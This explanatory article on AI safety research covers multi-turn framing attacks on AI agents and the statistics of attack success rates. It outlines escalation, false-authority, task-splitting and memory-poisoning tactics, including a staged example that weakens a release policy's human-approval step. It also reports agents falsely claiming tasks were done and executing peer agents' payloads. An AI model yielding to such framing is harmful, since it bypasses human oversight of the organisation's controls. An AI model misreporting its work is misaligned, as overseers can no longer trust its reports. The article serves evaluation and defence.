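# Multi-turn framing attacks on AI agents, and what attack success rates say about deployed safety

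## What multi-turn framing attacks on AI agents are

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act, for example by editing files or sending messages. In a multi-turn framing attack, an attacker tries to make an agent carry out a harmful request by sending several messages that make the request seem acceptable because it looks routine, authorised or urgent. The agent might well refuse the same request if it came alone and in plain words.

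*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scripted office tasks, gives a harmless example. An agent works in a test folder containing a company's policy for releasing machine-learning models. The policy requires a staging review, a safety sign-off and human approval before any release. A user asks the agent to list the files, then to explain the approval workflow, then to raise the minimum test coverage from 80% to 90%. These are all legitimate requests, and the edit makes the policy stricter. In the fourth message, the user says that the release is behind schedule and that a vice-president wants it out by Friday, then asks what is holding it up. The agent rereads the policy and names human approval as the longest step. In the fifth message, the user asks the agent to weaken that step, though the researchers withhold the exact wording. In the sixth, the user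 asks for a new summary of the policy to send to the team.

The first four messages would not worry a security reviewer, but the fifth would. The earlier messages don't make it any more legitimate, because the vice-president wanted speed and nobody with authority over the policy has agreed to change it.

### The basic terms

The model in this example only produces text, some of which requests actions. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, permissions, memory and instructions, and carries out the actions. Bisconti and colleagues write the whole system as S = (M, H, E), for model, harness and environment, where the environment is whatever the actions can change (here, the folder). The harness gives the model the state of the environment and the history so far, and the model responds with text and perhaps an action request. The harness checks the request and executes it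 if the rules permit, and the model's next input reflects the resulting change in the environment. The same model can therefore carry different risks under different harnesses; in this example, it could not have weakened the policy without permission to write files.

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) defines a turn as a user message, any tool calls the agent then makes, and the agent's response. One turn can therefore contain many actions. A session is a series of turns whose history the agent can see, so the example is one session of six turns. Its payload, the part of an attack that carries the harmful request, is in the fifth turn.

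Framing overlaps with two older terms, "jailbreak" and "indirect prompt injection". A jailbreak gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. An indirect prompt injection places instructions from someone other than the user in content the agent reads, such as a document or web page. Framing is how an attacker makes a request seem acceptable, so a single attack can deliver a framed request through injection and result in a jailbreak.

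### Why an agent's harm differs from a text's

A person has to read and use a chat model's harmful output before it does damage, whereas an agent can change a file, send a message or delete a record itself. An agent's written reply is also poor evidence of what it did. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents for two weeks with email accounts, a chat server and command-line access while twenty researchers tried to break them. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret without properly checking that the secret was gone. A model can also produce alarming text and change nothing. This is why the judge in *Boiling the Frog*, which decides whether an attack succeeded, is given the file but not the agent's reply.

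An action's harm also depends on circumstances that may not be clear from the wording of a request. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who first asks an assistant to summarise an internal sales report. In later messages, the user asks for customer-level records, adds urgency, claims that a manager has already approved, and asks the assistant to send the data outside the company. Sending a file is ordinary, but whether it is permitted here depends on the recipient, the contents and whether the approval is valid. An action that was allowed at turn three can be a violation at turn ten if the authorisation has lapsed in between. A suspicious-looking request can also be legitimate, and *BLINDSPOT* counts refusing one as a separate kind of failure. For example, an agent that refused every edit to an approval policy would resist attacks that rely on such edits, but it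 couldn't help the people who maintain the policy.

### Kinds of framing

Researchers categorize framing in different ways, and the categories overlap. Asif and colleagues sort their attacks into 22 families, each of which can have several labels. Nine families involve social engineering, and eight involve faking authority. Fourteen work in stages, and only three work in one shot.

*Gradual escalation* is the best-known pattern. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe it as spreading the objective across the conversation, so that each message may look benign while the accumulated context steers the model. By the time the request becomes explicit, the model may have accepted part of the framing or produced intermediate material that makes refusal less likely. Many safety mechanisms work best when a single message makes the harmful intent explicit, which escalation avoids.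 Asif and colleagues name four typical stages: establishing a legitimate task, escalating, reaching the action that matters for safety, and persisting afterwards. The deployment example follows these stages closely, with the deadline as the escalation.

An *assumed role or purpose* gives the requests an innocent explanation. In the automated test in *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), one model invents a benign persona, and another then pursues the harmful goal as that persona. This is difficult for the agent because honest people also hold such roles, and some of them make similar requests.

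The attacker can also *split a task* into parts that look innocent. Unlike in escalation, the requests need not get worse, and even the last may be unobjectionable by itself. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the agent version tool chaining, because a series of individually benign tool calls adds up to the malicious task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) makes the more general point that the harm comes from the combination of authorised actions. A safeguard that checks each tool call separately would pass them all.

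*False authority* covers claims about who is asking and what they may ask for. The attacker may pose as the agent's owner or cite an approval that nobody gave. More subtly, they may cite a real approval that has expired. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority, and one of their case studies is about owner impersonation. Unless the harness gives the agent a way to verify a claim, the agent can judge it only by its text.

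*Organisational pressure* doesn't have to involve a lie. A release may really be late, and a vice-president may really be impatient. Bisconti and colleagues use deadlines, supervisors' instructions and appeals to operational necessity in the middle turns of their scripts, and they treat peer pressure as a separate risk family. Their requests often look like the routine administrative work an office assistant is meant to do.

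With *false context*, the attacker changes what the agent takes to be true about its situation. Jiang and colleagues describe a shopping agent whose user wants low prices, but the product descriptions it reads gradually nudge it towards a brand. They also describe memory poisoning, in which the attacker plants false user preferences in the agent's long-term memory, which later serve to justify an action the agent would normally refuse. Chu explains that this is hard to spot because the planting looks like a normal write to memory, the exploitation looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. The history that the agent can see in the later session may show no sign of an attack.

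### Who the attacker is

Jiang and colleagues describe an interaction as a sequence of four-part steps: the user's prompt, the agent's action, the observation from the environment, and the agent's response. The notation helps separate attackers by the part they control. A malicious user writes some of the prompts, while someone who writes a web page or email the agent reads controls some of the observations.

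In research on misuse, the user is the attacker. Such attackers control the conversation directly but, as Jiang and colleagues point out, can reach only their own instance of the agent. This limit may matter less in an office, where an employee's agent can have permissions over shared files.

Research on injection instead assumes that the user can be trusted. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) also assumes that outside providers of content cannot be, and describes the agent as "honest but vulnerable". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the term agent hijacking for a type of indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes the weakness to the design of current agents, which generally combine a developer's trusted instructions and untrusted data into one input. The attacker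 may have little control over the system. In the 120 scenarios of *ClawSafety* (2026), the attacker cannot alter the model, its instructions or the software around it, and can place content in only one channel: a skill file (which tells the agent how to do some task), an email or a web page.

The framing can also come from another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested executed a malicious payload when a peer agent requested it, without a jailbreak. The experiment isolated trust between agents, so it shows what that trust can lead a model to do, not how often attackers exploit it. The framing lies more in the sender's position as a peer than in what it writes. Shapira and colleagues also saw unsafe practices spread from agent to agent in their live study.

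Practitioners now recognise these routes. OWASP (2025), an organisation best known for its lists of software security risks, ranked "agent goal hijack" first in its top ten risks for agentic applications. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list also includes insecure communication between agents, which lets attackers forge messages.

An attacker can combine these positions. In the hardest setting in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, one adversary controls both the user's messages and selected tool results, so a document can appear to support a claim made in the conversation. The agent has to respond differently to each position. It has to refuse a malicious user, even though it works for that user, but if the attack comes through injected content, it has to ignore the content and keep serving the user. A good result in one kind of test is therefore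 weak evidence about the other.

### From chat models to agents

The method entered the research literature through work on chat models. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, which described Crescendo, an attack that starts with an innocuous question and builds on the model's own replies. They compared it to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. Working by hand, with at most four attempts per task, they succeeded on nearly all their tasks against systems including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They also noted that benchmarks at the time tested only single-turn jailbreaks, and that multi-turn benchmarks are hard to build because each message depends on the particular model's last reply, so a fixed list of prompts won't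 work.

Four months later, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human attackers test four defences for chat models. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had at most 30 minutes per request. An attempt counted as a success only if both a human reviewer and a GPT-4o classifier confirmed it. The attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences whose reported attack success rates were in single digits under automated single-turn attacks. The researchers published 537 of the successful conversations as a dataset.

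The gap is striking, but the comparison changes two things at once, replacing programs with people and single prompts with conversations. Li and colleagues themselves urge caution about it. About 92% of the successes on the 240 requests took more than one turn, so the attackers did use the extra turns, but they might have succeeded without them.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agent misuse released in October 2024, contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks, in categories from fraud to harassment, that an agent can complete only by using several simulated tools. Its harm score gives partial credit for each step the agent gets right. Many models complied without any jailbreak. GPT-4o mini, for example, refused only 22% of the requests and had a harm score of 62.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%, but a fixed jailbreak text adapted from one used on chat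 models cut that to 17% and raised its harm score from 13.5% to 68.7%. Each task took many steps, but the user sent only one prompt, and the researchers list the absence of multi-turn attacks as a limitation.

In 2026, Talokar and colleagues wrote that benchmarks of agent misuse still mostly tested single prompts. Several multi-turn tests of agents appeared that year. *AgentLAB* came out in February with 644 test cases, and *Boiling the Frog* followed in May. *Adaptive Adversaries*, from July, uses attackers and defenders submitted by competition participants. In September, Asif and colleagues reported results for 13 models from more than 2,500 interactions that averaged 14.7 turns. The rate of unsafe completions ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3.

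Most of these studies report some form of attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which a judge (a person, a rule or a model) decides that the attacker succeeded. Even a low ASR, such as 2 per cent, is an average over attacks and scenarios chosen by researchers, who also limited how long the attacker could continue. Someone attacking a deployed agent picks the target, can often try again after a failure, and may need to succeed only once, so a low ASR may not mean that the agent is safe in use.

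## What an attack success rate measures

People usually read an attack success rate, which is a fraction, as a measure of something more general, such as how safe an agent is or whether one attack beats another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) examine when that reading is sound in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper from Microsoft. Their earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), argued that people generally shouldn't compare such rates across time, settings or systems. The later paper is more useful because it gives conditions under which a comparison would work. Its examples are jailbreaks of chat models. Most of its reasoning also applies to agents, although attacks that run over several turns fit some of its simpler assumptions less well.

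### The estimate and the estimand

Suppose a team tests its new jailbreak on a system and gets a success rate of 0.65, while an older jailbreak gets 0.40. The new one did better in this test, but it is less clear that it is the better jailbreak, because that claim also covers requests and runs the team never tried. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The trial matters because of what it implies about future patients. Statisticians call the observed figure the estimate, and the unknown figure for the wider population the estimand. A doctor would also ask whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost, before calling the treatment superior.

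A jailbreak test estimates the attack success probability, α. This probability has no definite value until someone specifies the attacks, the goals and what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues specify these with a threat model, M = (s, D, C). The success criterion s takes a request and a response, and returns 1 if the response is behaviour the system shouldn't show and 0 otherwise. D is a probability distribution over harmful goals. The conditions C are the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

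In the release-policy example, s might return 1 if the policy file no longer requires human approval and nobody with authority agreed to the change. D would cover the unauthorised changes that someone in the company might want. C would include six turns, one session, no retries, and a harness that lets the agent write to the folder. Changing any of these can change α, even with the same model.

A real test only approximates the threat model, with a judge J standing in for s and a finite list of requests standing in for D. Comparing rates therefore has two requirements. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means that it must make sense to compare the two estimands. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another fails this requirement, however many patients take part. The second is *measurement validity*, which means that each rate must be a good estimate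 of its own estimand, so the judge and the list must be good stand-ins. Confidence intervals establish neither, since they only cover chance variation. Precision isn't enough either because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, one could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly.

The US standards agency NIST draws a similar distinction for ordinary benchmarks, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across a broader population of similar ones (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*). NIST notes that evaluators may not make clear which they mean. If an attack succeeds on 5 of 100 test goals, 5% is the exact success rate for that run, but as an estimate for a wider population of goals it has a standard error of about two percentage points. That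 standard error assumes researchers drew the goals at random from the population, which they rarely do.

### Goals reached and attacks tried

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that most published attack success rates give the share of *goals* the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked, as the name suggests, and that papers differ in what counts as reaching a goal. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three versions in current use: the average over all attempts, the share of goals reached in at least one of N attempts, and the share reached by at least one of several attack variants.

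In a hypothetical test, an attacker tries each of five framings once on each of ten goals, for a total of 50 attempts. The framings succeed on two, four, three, two and one goals respectively, and together they succeed on six different goals.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate, using the first framing only | 2 of 10 goals | 20% |
| Average over attempts | 12 of 50 attempts | 24% |
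| Best single framing | 4 of 10 goals | 40% |
| Any-of-5 rate | 6 of 10 goals | 60% |

All four figures describe the same agent and the same 50 attempts. The same label can also refer to different measures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for something close to the last row and another used it for the third row.

An average over attempts also depends on which attacks people try. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports success rates over all of the more than 272,000 attempts in a public competition to hijack agents. Additional clumsy attempts would have lowered those rates without making the agents safer. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) makes the related point that a single rate for an attack isn't wrong, but is incomplete without the spread across variants of that attack.

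### How repetition raises the rate

Suppose that each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. The increase comes entirely from the number of tries, since the chance of success on each one stays the same.

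A test usually includes many goals, each with its own probability p of success per try, so the any-of-K rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over the goals. Two systems with the same one-shot rate can therefore have different any-of-K rates. For example, in a test of 100 goals, each try against system A might have a 5% chance of success on any given goal, while tries against system B always succeed on five goals and never on the other 95. Both systems have a one-shot rate of 5%. After 20 independent tries per goal, the expected any-of-K rate is about 64% for system A, because 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, but still 5% for system B.

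If an attack has a one-shot success rate of 5% and gets 20 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds must be between 5% and 64%, depending on how unevenly the risk is spread.

Neither system is clearly safer. An attacker with one particular goal will probably achieve it on system A after repeated attempts, but will most likely never achieve it on system B. An attacker who would accept any of the 100 goals can expect a success on either system after trying each goal once. The developer of system B has an easier job because the same five failures appear in every run, while a failure in system A may not recur when someone tries to reproduce it. An aggregate score hides these differences, and NIST suggests analysing results for each task as well as the aggregate.

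Real systems fall somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the probabilities of the different goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With shape parameters a and b, the share of goals still unreached after N tries is approximately

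[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The parameter a controls how fast the risk grows. When it is small, many goals have probabilities close to zero and hold out for a long time. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = 9.5 the one-shot rate is again 5%, but the any-of-N rate is about 44% after 20 tries and 90% after 1,000.

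The ranking of two attacks can depend on how many tries each is allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack with a lower one-shot success rate than its rival had the higher rate by 15 tries. They could also predict success rates at 1,000 tries from 100 tries per goal, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Their method needs far fewer tries than measuring the rate directly, but it assumes that tries are independent.

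Tests of agents also suggest that risk is uneven. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the average success rate in the US government's hijacking tests rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated the attacks. If every attack had a 57% chance and the tries were independent, two tries would already give 82%. So either some attacks were much less likely to work than others, or the repeated tries weren't independent.

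### When the tries are not independent

The formula above treats each try as a fresh draw, but an attacker who reads the agent's refusals learns from them. A more general version replaces p with h_k, the probability that try k succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. The probability of at least one success in K tries is then

1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_K).

If every h_k equals p, this reduces to the earlier formula. Suppose instead that the first try has a 5% chance of success, and that what the attacker learns from it raises the chance to 10% for each later try. After 20 tries, the total chance of success is 87%, compared with 64% for independent tries at 5% each. Repetition can also help less than the simple formula predicts. If the later tries are near-copies of one that has already failed, with a 1% chance each, the total is only about 22%. All three attackers have the same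 one-shot rate. Testers can estimate h_k by recording the try on which the attack first achieves each goal, which gives a discovery curve.

Attempts on different goals may not be independent either. Suppose a system C always accepts one of 20 framings, such as a particular kind of false approval, and always rejects the other 19. A test that tries each of 100 goals once, with a framing picked at random, will give a rate of about 5%, as it would for systems A and B. But an attacker who works through the framings on a single goal will find the accepted one within 20 tries, and can then reach each of the other 99 goals on the first try. Reaching all 100 goals would therefore take at most 119 tries, compared with an average of about 2,000 on system A.

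System C is the most worrying case for framing attacks because a framing can often be reused. An agent that accepts an unverified claim of authority when asked to edit a policy may well accept it when asked to send a file. A hundred test cases built on the same false claim may therefore provide little more evidence than a handful would. The calculated standard error would then be too small, because the calculation treats the cases as independent.

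Turns within a session are not independent tries either. The agent sees the history, so an early refusal may make it more careful later, and an early concession may make it less careful. The effects of an agent's actions can also outlast the session. If an attacker gets the agent to change a file on the third try and the tester doesn't restore it, the fourth try starts with the file already changed.

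### Two comparisons on Llama 2

Chouldechova and colleagues use two published comparisons to show what can go wrong. Both involve Llama 2, a family of chat models that Meta released in 2023, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

In the first, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared their own method, Generation Exploitation, with an existing one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), on the 13-billion-parameter chat model. They reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each request, the researchers sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model selected the most promising response for the judge to assess. GCG searches for text to add to the request. The researchers ran this search for 500 steps per request but then sampled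 only one response.

Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is therefore close to the rate of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, while GCG's 0.31 is the success rate for a single attempt. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once in 392. Generation Exploitation may still have been the better method, but this comparison can't show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the versions of its text from different steps of the search.

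They then reran the experiment with 49 samples per request at every setting. The one-shot rate stayed at around 0.2 for most settings, while the any-of-49 rate rose as the sampling became more random. More randomness made many of the easier requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance of success where they had almost none, so the average hardly changed. In effect, it made something like system B more like system A.

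The second comparison involves a large study by Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024), who tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Each method had about 50 chances per request, but the baseline, the plain request with no jailbreak, had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 chances too, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and got a success rate of 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 2.0, well above what most applications use.

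The effect also occurs at a lower temperature. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated plain requests to the same model at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. With one response per request, the success rate was zero according to all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. They recommend giving the plain request as many attempts as the attack gets. If an attacker may restart a framing attack ten times, a fair baseline would therefore include sending the plain request in ten fresh sessions. Without that baseline, a tester can't tell how much of the success rate came from the framing and how much from repeated attempts.

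### Errors by the judge

Even when two studies count in the same way, their judges can make different mistakes. Let TPR be the judge's true positive rate, the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Let FPR be its false positive rate, the share of real failures that it marks as successes. A fraction α of one-shot attacks really succeed and 1 − α really fail, so the expected rate is

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

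Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems with different expected attack success rates. Half of the attacks on each really succeed, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. If the judge catches 76% of the successes on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, the expected rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, the expected rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is the same for both systems. A tester can recover the true success rate α from the measured rate (ASR) using α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), where TPR is the share of successes the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly flags. But the tester needs to measure TPR and FPR separately for each system and each attack.

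False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose that 2% of attacks succeed, and that the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the failures. The expected reported success rate is 6.7%, and most of the reported successes are errors. Repeated attempts add more false positives. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if no attack had worked and the judge's errors were independent, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would still count 39.5% of goals as reached after 50 tries each.

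Automated judges also miss successful attacks. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four judges against the majority verdicts of human raters on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the successes, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. If half of all attacks succeeded, the rate measured with the weakest judge would be 3%, plus any false positives.

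*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the most pessimistic of these studies, compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels. It finds that the judges often do little better than chance and that their accuracy varies with the attack and the target model. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false positives. That attack sampled very many responses, which gave the judge many chances to mark a harmless one as harmful. However, people labelled only responses that an earlier automated judge had already marked as harmful. This excludes plain refusals, which any judge would get right, so "near chance" understates judges' accuracy across all responses. The correction also leaves out successful attacks that the earlier judge missed.

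In agent tests, a judge can often check what happened. It is easier to tell whether a file still requires human approval than whether a piece of text is dangerously helpful. But the file's contents don't show whether a change to it was authorised, which may be the point in dispute in a framing attack.

### Test requests that aren't harmful

The list of goals can be faulty too. In the study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, many of the 160 supposedly harmful requests succeeded without any jailbreak. The success rate for plain requests was between 0.31 and 0.52, depending on the model, and above 0.8 in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that some of these successes were not safety failures, because answering the requests would not break any reasonable reading of the policies they were meant to test. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another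 was for an explanation of how adult websites' paid subscriptions work.

They also reviewed the ten requests about political activities, for which the original study had reported success rates above 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one request and clearly would not for two, while the other seven were borderline. Several of the requests asked whether the model *could* do something, so a model could answer yes without doing it. Nobody had checked that requests were equally difficult across categories, so a higher success rate for one kind of harm may only mean that its requests were easier.

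This problem is harder to avoid with framing attacks, because whether an action is harmful often depends on who may authorise it. If a test script doesn't specify this, an agent that complies may be doing its job, but the test will count it as a failure. The designer therefore has to decide who may authorise what before the test begins, and give the agent some way to find out.

### Where no rate is needed

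Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) that produces rates for comparison. Much red teaming aims instead to find failures that nobody had thought of. They call this a kind of "existence proof". If an attacker gets an agent to weaken an approval policy once, the developer knows that it can happen and can start working on a fix. The objections about counting rules and goal distributions don't apply here, although someone still has to check that the failure is real.

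A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Even if a tester draws 100 goals at random and every attack fails, a system with a true rate of 3% would produce that result about one time in 20. If the tester chose the goals by hand, this calculation has no clear population to apply to. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make a similar distinction in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. A benchmark samples from a declared set of cases and can estimate performance on it. Open-ended red teaming changes the cases as it goes, so it is better at discovering failures but can't measure how common they are. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend using both.

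### What a multi-turn test should report

Ulurmak and Kurban also describe what a safety test must specify before its result can be interpreted. It should define the prohibited behaviour, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and when they stop, and how the judge treats refusals and partial compliance. It should measure how much the defence reduces usefulness and increases needless refusals. It should also identify the exact system, including the model version, instructions, sampling settings and tool permissions. If any of these is missing, two rates that look comparable may measure different things.

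They want testers to set several limits on the number of attempts in advance and report the success rate at each. Choosing a limit afterwards would let a developer stop while the rate still looks low, or let the inventor of an attack continue until it looks high. The report should give both the success rate per attempt and the cumulative rate, with confidence intervals, and say how much the attempts differed. Few developers publish enough data for this. Ulurmak and Kurban looked for public evidence on ten leading models and found single-attempt rates for seven and 100-attempt rates for two.

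For multi-turn attacks, they ask for four more details:

- **The maximum number of turns.** A rate from conversations of up to five turns doesn't tell a reader what would happen over 20.
- **Whether the attacker sees hidden policy signals.** An attacker who can see a safety filter's score, for example, can learn more from a failure than one who sees only a refusal.
- **Whether the conversation resets between trials.** If it doesn't, earlier trials can affect later ones. With an agent, the same goes for its files and long-term memory.
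- **Whether success means one harmful response or a completed harmful task.** An agent might agree to weaken the approval policy and then fail to edit the file. This would be a success under the first rule and a failure under the second.

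## Single-turn and multi-turn tests compared under controlled conditions

Multi-turn attacks usually have higher success rates than single-turn ones, but this doesn't show that the conversation is the cause. In *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, an automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with single-turn attacks and 86% of the time when it had five turns. The paper attributes the increase to the attacker adapting to the model's replies and gradually steering it. But five independent tries, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so the extra tries alone could explain the increase if the requests were equally difficult.

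An extra turn gives the attacker another try and a reply to learn from. It also adds to the history that the model sees, which is where framing builds up. A fair test of framing would therefore give the single-turn attacker the same number of tries and let it learn from each reply, but start each try in a new conversation so the model doesn't see the earlier ones.

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes close to this design. Its multi-turn attacks get one attempt of up to five turns, and its single-turn attacks get roughly the same number of calls to the target model. One single-turn method, PAIR, sends up to five prompts and revises each one based on the previous reply, but every prompt starts a new conversation with the target model. If a multi-turn attacker that was equally good at writing prompts did better than PAIR, the conversation history would probably be the reason.

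Many comparisons lack this control. *TRACE* (2026) counts a multi-turn attack as successful if any turn succeeds, which gives multi-turn attacks more chances than single-turn ones. It reports success rates of 25% to 95% for seven multi-turn attacks on Qwen-3.5-9B, and about 6% and 7% for two single-turn attacks. Like most research on this question, these three papers test chat models, so their results apply to agents only indirectly.

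### Cisco's paired tests

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports single-turn and multi-turn tests of 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They tested the underlying chat models without the system prompts, filters and other software of a deployed product. Each model received 2,006 prompts in the single-turn test, which makes 30,090 in total. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks across all the models, and the attacker could adapt from turn to turn.

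Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. These are the results for nine of the models:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
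| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The models rank very differently on the two tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn attack success rate of the 15 models but the lowest multi-turn rate. Gemini 3 Pro's single-turn rate was about half of Nova 2 Lite's, but its multi-turn rate was nine times as high. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same single-turn rate, but GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate was more than double Claude Opus 4.5's. It was also about double the multi-turn rates of the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, which were both between 12% and 13%. Someone choosing a model by its single-turn score could easily choose badly for long conversations.

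Conley and Chang don't explain why the rates for all three Nova models moved the other way, falling in the multi-turn tests. An attacker with several turns can always begin by sending the single-turn prompt. If both tests had used the same goals and prompts, and success on any turn counted, the extra turns couldn't have lowered the rate. Nova Lite's rate fell by more than half, which is far too much to be chance, so the tests must have differed in something besides the number of turns, such as the goals or the attackers' tactics.

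The single-turn prompts used their own templates, including impersonation and paraphrase. The most successful prompts asked for content such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The Nova models may be unusually weak against those templates or unusually willing to produce that content. The published results can't confirm either explanation.

The two tests also gave attackers different numbers of tries. A single-turn attack was one prompt and one reply, while a multi-turn attacker could respond to refusals. Conley and Chang state no limit on the number of turns and don't match the goals across the two tests. If every goal were equally vulnerable and every try independent, GPT-5.4's attack success rate would rise from 2.74% to 24.68% in about ten tries. Gemini 3 Pro's increase would take about seven tries, and Claude Opus 4.5's between five and six. It would take more tries if some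 goals were more vulnerable than others, but these numbers are small enough that extra tries could explain much of the increase. Conley and Chang call their design "comparative rather than causal".

The margins of error are probably too small, because the confidence intervals treat the 6,986 attacks as independent trials even though they came from only 1,456 conversations. For a model with GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate and an average number of attacks, that method gives a margin of about 4 percentage points. If attacks in the same conversation always had the same result, the margin would be nearly 9 points. A wider margin wouldn't affect the large differences, but it makes the order of the Claude models, which all scored between 11% and 16%, quite uncertain.

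The comparison between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast is better controlled, because both were given the same tests. Turning on reasoning, a setting that makes the model work through a problem before it answers, cut the multi-turn attack success rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. It cut the single-turn rate by less, from 34.15% to 23.98%. A safety result for "Grok 4.1 Fast" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states whether reasoning was on, and a customer who switches reasoning off to save time or money may not know that this also makes attacks more likely to succeed.

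Conley and Chang also compared five kinds of multi-turn strategy. Role-play had the highest average success rate, at 29.89%, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.04%. Success rates varied much more between models than between strategies. For each strategy, the rate for the most vulnerable model was at least 79 percentage points higher than the rate for the least vulnerable. The low average for gradual escalation is a little surprising given its reputation, but these averages don't measure how much any strategy gained from using several turns.

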